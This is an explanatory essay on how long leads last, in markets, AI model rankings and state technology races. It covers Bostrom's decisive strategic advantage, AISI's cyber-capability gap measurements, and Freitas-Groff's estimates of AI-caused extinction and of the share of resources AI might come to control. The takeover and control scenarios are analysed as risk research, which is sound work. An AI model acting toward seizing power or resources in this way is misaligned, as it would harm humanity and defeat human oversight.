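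Leads in market share can last far longer once a market has matured. *Advertising Age* reported in 1983 that 19 of 25 brands that led their categories in 1923, such as Wrigley chewing gum and Campbell's soup, were still leading. Golder and Tellis describe these as select categories with unusually stable shares, so the 76% of brands that kept their lead isn't a base rate. They could identify the pioneer in 12 of these categories, and the pioneer was the long-running leader only in vegetable shortening.

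Even among survivors, the benefit of being first seems to fade. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* studied surviving brands in 34 categories of frequently purchased goods. The pioneer's advantage was greater when the second brand took longer to enter the market, but the second brand had caught up after more than two decades.

### How soon do competitors arrive?

A firm that pioneers a product has the market to itself until competitors enter. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time from first sale to competitors' entry for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

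That is nearly a tenfold fall, and evidence against assuming that a firm with a new product will have the market to itself for long. But 46 cases spread over a century leave only a few for any one period, so one or two very long monopolies could greatly raise an early average. These were also major innovations, and rivals have less reason to copy a minor product and no reason to copy one that doesn't sell.

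If the sample includes only products that eventually faced competition, right truncation could also explain part of the drop from 33 years to 3.4, as it may with adoption lags, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

A competitor's arrival ends a pioneer's time as the only seller, but not necessarily its lead in sales. A pioneer that meets its first rival after three years may still outsell every competitor for another thirty.

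### How long do high profits last?

Strategy researchers usually study profit, because a firm with an advantage should earn more than its competitors. In the 1990s, many came to believe that markets had entered a period of *hypercompetition*, in which advantages disappeared faster than before.

Wiggins and Ruefli (2005), in *Schumpeter's ghost*, found support for this view across a broad range of industries, not just high technology. Their sample covered 6,772 American corporations in 40 industries from the 1970s to 1997, according to Vaaler and McNamara (2010) in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive*. Wiggins and Ruefli used a statistical test to sort firms into superior, ordinary and inferior groups, and looked for firms that stayed in the superior group for at least ten years in a row.

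Wiggins and Ruefli found that few firms sustained superior performance. Only 7.78% of observations met their test using profit relative to operating assets, and 3.77% did using Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. As the period went on, firms with a long run of superior performance became less likely to sustain it, and those that lost it became less likely to regain it. They also found that lasting success increasingly came from a series of short advantages instead of a single long one.

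The case for hypercompetition rests on how often firms have to make risky decisions. McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2003), in *Same as It Ever Was*, illustrate this with 100 businesses that each have an 80% chance of keeping their performance steady whenever they choose a new technology. If they choose every five years, they make two choices in a decade, and 64 of the businesses stay steady throughout. If they choose every year, only about 11 do:

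100 × 0.8² = 64, but 100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11

To keep 64 businesses steady with yearly choices, the chance of getting through each choice would have to rise to nearly 96%. So leads can get much shorter even if managers are as good as before.

McNamara and colleagues didn't find the lasting decline that this argument implies. In more than 110,000 yearly results from nearly 20,000 businesses between 1978 and 1997, performance became less stable until the late 1980s and then more stable again. A researcher whose data stopped in 1988 might have reported a permanent change. They studied the business lines of publicly traded companies and excluded small businesses, including those with sales below $10 million, so their results provide little evidence about start-ups.

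Vaaler and McNamara object that Wiggins and Ruefli looked mainly at the winners, although fast innovation should also affect average and failing firms. They also point out that the earlier study covered just seven high-technology industries. Their test used 2,309 businesses in 31 industries that spend heavily on research. They found no general fall in stability, but the very best performers became less able to stay on top. The finding about top performers partly supports Wiggins and Ruefli, and these are the relevant firms when asking how long leads last.

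The wider literature is divided too. Lindskov (2021) lists three studies that found hypercompetition and four that didn't. Two of those four are by McNamara and Vaaler and one is by Lindskov's team, so the four are not fully independent. Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021) repeated much of the 2003 study with Danish firms because differences in method had made earlier results hard to compare.

Estimates of how long an advantage lasts also vary widely. INSEAD's *Why some companies are more profitable for years longer than their competitors* (2018) reports on Wibbens's model of 4,000 American firms over three decades, which puts the average at 18 years, compared with earlier estimates of about five. Wibbens included resources that help a firm renew itself, such as good planning and teams that buy other companies. A firm that replaces each lost advantage with a new one will have a long lead in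 profit even if each advantage is brief.

### Leads that are still running

Any study of how long leads last has to account for leads that haven't ended. We know only their minimum length, so they are right-censored, like some of the usage lags between countries.

Suppose a researcher has data on five leads. Three ended after 6, 12 and 18 months, and two are still running at 10 and 24 months. The median of the three that ended is 12 months, which is probably too short because longer leads are more likely to be still running and so left out. Treating the running leads as if they had just ended doesn't help in this example, since the median of all five is also 12 months.

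The *Kaplan-Meier estimate* uses each running lead for as long as someone has observed it. Whenever a lead ends, the researcher calculates what fraction of the leads still under observation survived that moment, and multiplies these fractions together:

share surviving past month t = product of (1 − leads ending ÷ leads under observation), for every ending up to month t

| Month | What happens | Under observation just before | Estimated share surviving |
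|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One lead ends | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 | One lead is still running when its data stop | 4 | 80% |
| 12 | One lead ends | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 18 | One lead ends | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 24 | One lead is still running when its data stop | 1 | 27% |

The median is month 18, the first month at which the survival estimate falls to 50% or below. The lead that was still running at 10 months counts as surviving at month 6, but it is left out of the calculation for month 12 because nobody knows whether it lasted that long.

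The method assumes that the leads still running at any point are as likely to end soon as the others. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on five cases. If the lead that ended at 12 months had lasted 19, for example, the median would be 19 months.

One of the 16 post-war pioneers, RCA, still had the largest share of its market when Golder and Tellis checked. It had entered the market for colour televisions in 1954. Counting the full length of its lead would raise the average above 12 years, but the median would stay at five because RCA's lead was already far longer than that.

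### The top of the AI rankings

AI companies lose first place much faster than the makers of soup or televisions. In a 2026 analysis of its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Before that period, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for about a year.

Starting the count in February 2024 leaves out GPT-4's long lead. Including it would barely change the median but would raise the average from about seven weeks to nearly ten. GPT-4 led for about 30% of the time between its release in March 2023 and June 2026. Leads have been much shorter since then, but one long lead is too little evidence to show what was normal before 2024.

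More recent rankings have changed just as quickly. On 7 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with a score of 53 on a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release, and by the end of the month Opus 5.5 was leading with 58.

Time at the top doesn't show how far behind the other models are. One measure of that is how long *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best models of any kind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that this took about three months on average. Like the gap that Agarwal and Gort measured, this lag is the time a leader has before others can offer something similar.

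The newer figures are harder to convert into months. Xiaomi says its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, nearly 12 points below Opus 5.5. The lag in months depends on when the best closed model first scored 46.3 on the same version of the index.

No open-weight model had matched Astra or Opus 5.5 on that index by late September, so these lags are also censored, and their full length was not yet known. Averaging the lags of only the models already matched will underestimate the typical lag, especially if the latest models are harder to match.

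### Why a company can lose first place and stay ahead

Rankings of models can make companies look less secure than they are. If a company tops an index with three models in a row, each for seven weeks, no model leads for long but the company has led for 21 weeks. Indices also give first place to a model that is ahead by a single point, a gap that may be too small for customers to notice or may be measurement error.

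Customers don't switch every seven weeks, because they have saved conversations, signed contracts and built software around a particular model. ChatGPT kept gaining users while the leader on Epoch's index changed repeatedly.

Revenue leads aren't permanent, though. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion that month, and Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. If these figures are right and comparable, Anthropic was well ahead in the summer and OpenAI may have caught up by autumn.

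The lead in computing power changes hands more slowly because companies need time to build data centres and obtain chips. Having the most computing power doesn't guarantee having the best model. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, but OpenAI's Astra had the top score on Epoch's capabilities index. However, the size of a single site is a poor measure of a company's total computing power.

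The most important lead may be in unreleased models, which no public index can measure. Two companies might take turns releasing the best model, each staying on top for seven weeks. If one releases its models as soon as they are ready and the other first uses each model internally for three months, the public ranking would look like an even race, even though the second company would always be three months ahead.

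OpenAI has at least one strong model that it hasn't released. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by that model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Outsiders can examine the manuscripts but can't tell how far the model is ahead of its rivals, because other companies may have unreleased models too.

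## How long do states keep a technological lead?

Governments worry more about which country has the best AI model than about which company does. How long a country's technological lead seems to last depends on what kind of lead is meant. A lead in a single device can be short, as when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Britain's lead in industry as a whole lasted roughly a century. Countries' places in the world's ranking can last even longer, since those whose ancestors had advanced technology in 1500 still tend to be richer today.

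### How soon does a second state build the same device?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination. To see how far apart competitors usually are, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military reasons or prestige.

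| Technology | First state | Second state | Bostrom's lag | Third state in his table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
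| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

The median lag is 20 months. Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, a rival even a few months behind would probably be too late. If the same change took decades, several countries would go through it together.

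Some of these lags depend heavily on what counts as the same device, as Bostrom acknowledges. His table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, nine months after the American one, but he measures a 36-month lag to a 1955 test, the first Soviet one in which most of the power came from fusion. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. The American lag is three weeks if Alan Shepard's suborbital flight counts as a match, but ten months if the match is the first American orbit, in February 1962. For intercontinental missiles, Bostrom counts from deployment, which puts the Americans four months ahead. Counting from the first full-range test flight puts the Soviet Union 15 months ahead, with a flight in August 1957 against an American one in November 1958. Using the lags of nine, ten and 15 months instead lowers the median from 20 months to 12.5.

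Bostrom offers the six races as examples, not as a sample, and they are far from independent. All six involve the same two rivals, and four depend on rockets. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the first satellite and Gagarin's flight all used rockets from a single family.

His older examples have much longer lags. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese did. He thinks knowledge now travels faster, which is plausible. But a modern lead can go unnoticed. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978 without knowing anyone was ahead.

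### States that never followed

The second state to acquire a technology is by definition the fastest follower, so its lag is weak evidence of how long other states take. In Bostrom's table, the third state acquired each technology a median of 8.5 years after the first. China took between 12 and 42 years, with a median of 17.

Many states never followed. Bostrom lists ten countries and six technologies, and gives no date for 18 of the 60 combinations. These blanks don't affect his lags, which measure only the time until a second state had the technology. They also understate how often states fail to follow, because he lists only countries that have built nuclear weapons or probably did. Japan, for example, launched a satellite two months before China but isn't in the table because it has no nuclear weapons.

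Ten of the world's roughly 190 states have built nuclear weapons in eight decades, so the median lag among all states can't yet be calculated and may never exist. But most of the other states didn't try, and some that could probably have succeeded, such as Sweden, chose to stop. The relevant group for judging whether a determined rival can catch up is the states that made a serious attempt, including those that failed.

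The political scientist Michael Horowitz took a broader view in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which covers battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. He argues that an innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or makes armed forces reorganise. An expensive weapon that fits existing routines favours rich states, while one that requires a new kind of organisation can hurt them. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were using carriers more effectively. Horowitz examines why some states adopted an innovation and others didn't, which Bostrom's lags can't show. But he also picked major innovations, so his cases don't provide a base rate.

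### Leading an industrial era

A state can be first with a device and still lose economic leadership to a rival. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding compares the industrial revolutions to find out why this leadership passes from one country to another. He thinks it goes to the country that spreads a *general-purpose technology*, one with uses throughout the economy, faster than its rivals do. The usual explanation is that it goes to the country that dominates the most innovative new industries.

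Ding's best evidence comes from the late nineteenth century, when the United States overtook Britain. Steel, electricity, chemicals and cars helped make America the leading economy, but according to a *New Yorker* article on Ding's book, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations. Germany was stronger in chemicals. In Ding's account, America gained its advantage by using machinery across many industries and training large numbers of ordinary engineers to do it. He gives a similar explanation for the late twentieth century, when Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, but American firms used computers more widely and Japan never overtook the United States.

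These leads last much longer than a weapons monopoly. Britain's lasted for roughly the nineteenth century. The United States passed Britain in output per worker around 1900, and no large economy has passed it since. One finished lead and one ongoing lead are far too few to estimate how long such leads usually last.

Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample for choosing between theories. Historians know how each contest ended, so they can more easily pick the technology that mattered and call it general-purpose. America's rise has other explanations, including that by 1900 it had nearly twice as many people as Britain and far more land and coal. Ding's cases are still good counterexamples to the idea that the country that invents most must win.

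### Does the ranking last for centuries?

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations determined in 1000 BC?*, looked much further back. They recorded which technologies the predecessors of today's countries had in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500, covering agriculture, transport, communication, industry and war. They then tested whether countries with more of these technologies at one date also had more at the next, and whether they are richer and use more modern technology today.

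Comin, Easterly and Gong found significant persistence in technology from 1000 BC to AD 0 and from AD 0 to 1500. Technology in 1500 was also strongly related to income today. The evidence for a direct link from 1000 BC to the present is weaker than their title, "Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 B.C.?", suggests. In the 2006 version, they say only that technology that old matters "in some plausible specifications".

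We should expect the link to weaken with time. Suppose the correlation between one date and the next is always 0.8, and older technology matters only through what came after it. Technology in 1500, one step away, would then account for 64% of the variation in the present (0.8²). Technology in 1000 BC is three steps away, so its correlation with the present would be 0.8³, or about 0.51, and it would account for 26%.

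Migration also makes a country's past harder to interpret. Few people in what is now the United States had the technologies on the 1500 list, but most Americans today descend from people who lived elsewhere. EconLog's discussion of this research points out that early development predicts modern prosperity when researchers measure it by ancestry instead of location. The lasting advantage may therefore come from knowledge and institutions that people carry with them, rather than from the place.

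*Another, Simpler Look* compares economic complexity, income and city size in eight to eleven regions at 16 points over as much as ten thousand years. The ranking of regions stays fairly stable for a while and then changes, which challenges the idea that leads persist for very long periods. With so few regions, one or two big moves can make the whole ranking look unstable, but the finding is still a warning against projecting a 500-year pattern forward indefinitely.

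Even very strong persistence in technological rankings wouldn't determine which country comes first. If only the top two of 100 countries swap places, the correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.99999. China's failure to build on its early inventions is one of the most famous reversals in history, but The Wilson Quarterly's *How Nations Get Ahead* notes that such cases are too few to overturn the worldwide pattern. It adds that Comin, Easterly and Gong don't claim to predict the future, since technology now spreads much faster. Their study is nearly irrelevant to the contest between America and China, but more relevant to whether poor countries will get much out of AI.

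### How far behind is China in AI?

Claims about a decisive lead in AI vary in strength. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing rarely use Bostrom's term. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, writes of "robust military superiority", which a country could have without dominating the world. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that whoever builds superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He also warns that China is still in the race.

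The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made one of the more careful measurements of the gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with leading American models that can't be downloaded. AISI matched each Chinese model with an American model that had similar results and compared their release dates. The gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

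The measured lag depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on the network was therefore more than seven months, which AISI's headline range doesn't reflect. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

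AISI warns against inferring the gap in other abilities from these results. The comparison is also between open and private models, so it measures the gap between China and America only indirectly. Companies in both countries may have better models that they haven't released. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a broader estimate, based on other organisations' data, of four to eight months between open and private models. It likewise finds that the gap has narrowed over two years.

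A gap measured this way describes leads that have already ended. In April 2026, two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, released in June, still only matched the American models of the previous winter. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

A later test suggests catching up may take longer this time. AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, partly by asking it to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The article suggests that *distillation*, training one model on another's output, may help explain the result. A company that relies on distillation can follow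 a leader closely but will struggle to copy abilities in models it can't use.

Months of delay may matter less than price if Ding is right about how countries win. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A factory owner or a small hospital might well prefer the cheaper model, even if it is five months behind. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that America also needs more electricity, more manufacturing, and companies and workers that actually use AI. Without these, it warns, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint. The United States makes the most capable models, but according to Microsoft, it is well behind Singapore and France in the share of people who use generative AI.

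### Could automated research turn a short lead into a decisive one?

A six-month lead matters more when a technology changes quickly. If AI systems start doing most AI research, progress could speed up so much that the leader gets very far ahead in those six months. Bostrom illustrates this with two projects that each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Progress is slow for the first nine months and fast for the last three, once the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do. If one project starts six months before the other, it finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the fast stage.

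Both projects follow the same path, so the lead is six months throughout. What grows is the amount of progress that fits into it:

lead in years of ordinary progress = lead in years × how much faster progress has become

If research becomes ten times as fast, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. That matches the longest lag in Bostrom's table and is slightly longer than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. If research becomes a hundred times as fast, the same lead equals 50 years of progress, roughly the difference between the fighter planes of 1941 and those of the 1991 Gulf War. None of the six races had a gap that large. Measuring the lag in months, as AISI does, would give no warning, because the lag could stay at six months while the gap in ability grew very quickly.

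The strongest reason for doubt is that technology usually spreads before one group can exploit it. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's chapter, includes a reply by Paul Christiano, who argues that a small group with better technology normally gets overtaken because it still does less research than the rest of the world combined. He adds that the group has good reason to sell its inventions, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered possible but unlikely.

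This reply works better against companies than against states. A country with a quarter of the world's research capacity would only need to triple its productivity to match all the others combined. Christiano also concedes that states share less in wartime, although he expects them to form coalitions until only a handful of factions remain. Bostrom adds that a follower can fall so far behind that it no longer understands what the leader is doing, and that a leader may be able to stop leaks or sabotage its rivals.

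The atomic bomb shows that even a real monopoly can be hard to use, partly because research can advance faster than factories can produce weapons. For four years only the United States had the bomb, and some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with it. The American government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the proposal, and an arms race followed. One reader of Grace's notes argued that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked at once and kept building bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled a country that had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

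The same readers found a precedent for the opposite view in the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. In each, a few hundred men with better weapons, helped by smallpox and large numbers of local allies, brought down a state of millions. Their technological lead was far more than a few months of progress, so the conquests are relevant only if automated research opens up a gap of that size. Like the bomb, the conquests come to mind because of how they ended, and nobody in the discussion counted the expeditions with better weapons that failed.

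How long Chinese developers take to match Mythos Preview will be some evidence about whether leads are getting harder to close. A delay well beyond seven months would be consistent with American companies extending their lead by using AI in their research, but it would fit equally well with a chip shortage in China or one unusually good American model.

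## How often have feared technologies done the harm predicted, or been held back?

Governments competing to lead in a technology often hear that it is dangerous, and it would help them to know how often such warnings come true. Two surveys of past alarms, mostly about chemicals, pollution and disease, seem to have opposite results. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong collected 26 alarms and judged them all false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alarms that critics had called false, and agreed with the critics about only four.

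### Green and Armstrong's 26 alarms

Green and Armstrong used forecasting by analogy, which they had earlier tested on real conflicts, to predict how the alarm over global warming would turn out. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) reports that they searched the literature and asked experts for similar cases, which produced 71 suggestions. They kept the 26 that met three criteria: the alarm was based on forecasts of a catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment; experts, politicians and the media endorsed it; and people called for strong action.

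The two men then coded each alarm independently and rated the accuracy of its forecasts from −1 (wrong direction) to +1. They concluded that none of the forecasts had proved correct, according to *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (2011), which Armstrong, Green and Soon prepared as testimony to the US Congress. A corrected version, *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, adds that governments imposed regulations in 23 cases, that none of these worked, and that 20 did harm. It recommends that Congress stop funding climate research and repeal regulations based on global warming. *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) still used the same 26 cases.

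A score of zero out of 26 is hard to believe. Scientists still agree that chemicals in fridges and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and that warning should pass the three tests for inclusion. Green and Armstrong must either have left it out or coded it as inaccurate.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), liked Green and Armstrong's general approach but disputed much of their coding. He checked the two cases he knew something about. Green and Armstrong had rated the alarm over radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, −1 for accuracy, which taken literally means that radon prevents lung cancer. Gelman had worked on a large radon project and understood that the gas causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They also gave −1 to the alarm over electrical wiring and cancer,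 where he thought the consensus of no effect called for a 0. One of his readers pointed out that their scale for government policy had only one favourable option, effective, alongside harmful, ineffective and uncertain.

A bigger problem is that a successful precaution can look like a false alarm. If a government bans a dangerous chemical and nobody falls ill, the record contains a frightening forecast and no disaster. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of what would have happened without the ban. Green and Armstrong judged that none of the 23 interventions had worked, so they did not credit any alarm with predicting a disaster that governments then prevented.

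Green also used the word "false" loosely. He wrote in The Gazette that the alarms were false either completely or to such an extent that the remedies did much greater harm than the problem. By that standard, a warning about a real danger counts as false if the government's response does much more harm than the danger.

### Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms

Under the *precautionary principle*, roughly, governments should act against a serious and plausible risk without waiting for proof. According to Cambridge Network's summary, critics see it as a crude way of stopping new technologies. They predict that governments following it will regulate many things that turn out to be harmless.

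*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) looks at examples of this mistake. It is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, whose earlier volume covered only dangers that governments ignored for too long. Its cases come from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), a study that used a literature search and expert interviews to find claims of over-regulation. Four works supplied most of the 88 cases.

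To count as a *regulatory false positive*, a case had to meet two conditions. An authority must have taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner checked each case against reviews by international bodies where they could find them, then national reviews, then journal articles. Adding up the cases in their list gives these totals:

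| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were American restrictions on irradiating food, the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only saccharin and food irradiation involve fear of a technology.

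Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments missed, but their data can't support this comparison. They drew their candidate false positives from claims that somebody had overreacted, so their count measures how often those claims were correct. It leaves out false positives that nobody complained about, and the missed dangers come from a separate set of hand-picked cases.

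The share of false alarms also depends on which cases are counted. Four false alarms are about 5% of all 88 cases, but 12.5% of the 32 judged to be either a real risk or a false positive. Someone who wants to know whether fears are justified, rather than whether governments over-regulate, would also count the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but the case is excluded because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 alarms that led to no regulation were false, counting them would raise the share to 15 out of 43, or 35%.

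Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and say they made their method transparent so that others could repeat it. They are still confident that the number of true false positives is small.

### How the same alarm gets opposite verdicts

Some alarms appear on both lists. For example, PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) includes mercury in fish, under Green's name for it, as one of the 26.

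| Alarm | Green and Armstrong | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in homes | Inaccurate | Real risk |
| Mercury in fish | Inaccurate | Real risk |
| Electrical wiring or electromagnetic fields | Inaccurate | Still uncertain |

Global warming itself is on Hansen and Tickner's list, as a real risk.

Green and Armstrong include an alarm only if somebody forecast a catastrophe, so the forecast fails if the harm is real but modest. Hansen and Tickner ask only whether the risk exists. They classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although most American forests had no known damage. By their standard, a prediction that acid rain would kill forests everywhere would count as right, even though it would fail Green and Armstrong's test.

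The two surveys also place the burden of proof differently. Proving that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A rule that requires high confidence of no harm will therefore leave many cases undecided, and Hansen and Tickner left 32 undecided. Green and Armstrong required a known outcome, so they had no undecided category for the cases they kept.

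Even if we knew how often such warnings were false, that wouldn't be enough to decide whether to act on the next one. The swine flu programme cost about $224 million, including lawsuits, and the vaccine appears to have caused some cases of a rare nerve disease. The 1968 flu pandemic killed an estimated 33,000 Americans and cost the country an estimated $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a repeat, it would have been worth the money as long as the chance of a repeat was above about 6%, ignoring inflation and any deaths from the flu or the vaccine. Acting on such warnings could therefore be sensible even if nine in ten were false.

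### Freitas-Groff's count of threatening inventions

Nobody on either list had warned of human extinction from AI, so that fear requires a different reference class. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected several in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). For one of them, he picked the inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction, whether or not anyone had feared them.

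None of them caused extinction, so the simple base rate is zero, whether the list has three inventions or 3,000. To get a more useful number, Freitas-Groff started with a *prior*, an estimate made before looking at the record. His was a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which averages 50% but puts most of its weight on rates near 0% or 100%. In effect, it adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is

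0.5 ÷ (n + 1) = 1 ÷ (2 + 2n)

With no record at all, the estimate is 50%. One harmless invention lowers it to 25%, and ten lower it to 4.5%. He also calculated how high the true rate could be before a clean record became a one-in-a-hundred fluke, which is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). His figures for extinction within ten years of an invention imply these counts:

| What he counted | Number implied | Estimated chance of extinction | Rate at which a clean record is a 1% fluke |
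|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of threatening invention | 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Single threatening inventions | 91 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Threatening inventions, inferred from the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening | About 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |

As with lamps, the estimate depends on what is counted. Counting single inventions instead of categories cuts it by a factor of more than eight, from the same history. The 91 inventions are separate tests only if each brought a new danger, and a slightly better version of an old weapon may not have.

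Much of this gap disappears if AI and past technologies are counted in the same unit. The ten categories contain about nine inventions each. If advanced AI also consists of nine inventions, each with a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is nearly 5%, close to the estimate for one category. Applying the rate for a single invention to all of AI would understate the risk.

Freitas-Groff's estimates also depend heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, would roughly double them, to 8.3% for the ten categories and 1.1% for the 91 inventions. He thinks his own estimates are probably too high, because they start from even odds and ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived, so he suggests treating them as an upper bound.

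### His other reference classes

Freitas-Groff also looked at newly dominant species, defective products, known extinction risks and the AI systems built so far. These are his estimates for a period of fifty years:

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
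| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0% to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0% to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | Chance of extinction | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

He gives the most weight to newly dominant species, because people who worry about AI often compare its arrival with the arrival of humans. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. As far as he knows, no other ape has done anything similar, so dividing by the eight species of great ape lowers the rate to about 6%, and dividing by 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. The estimate therefore depends far more on whether species such as gorillas count as earlier "superintelligent" species than on any detail of the fossil record.

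The products class is a looser comparison. Its highest figure, 58.5%, is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, and most of those recalls involved no risk of death. The estimates from existing AI systems are weaker still. He extrapolated from at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people to one that kills eight billion, and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data.

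Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that advanced AI might come to control, using figures such as the half of the world's land that humans use, the share of assets that governments and companies hold, and forecasts of automation. He estimated that an invention with the potential to transform the world has about an 18% chance of doing so within fifty years.

Overall, he puts the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average of 0.03% to 4%. For control of resources, he gives 5% to 60%, with an average of 16% to 26%. One component of the second average looks wrong, because he puts the average forecast of AI's share of the economy at 30.5%, but each of the seven forecasts he lists is above 50%.

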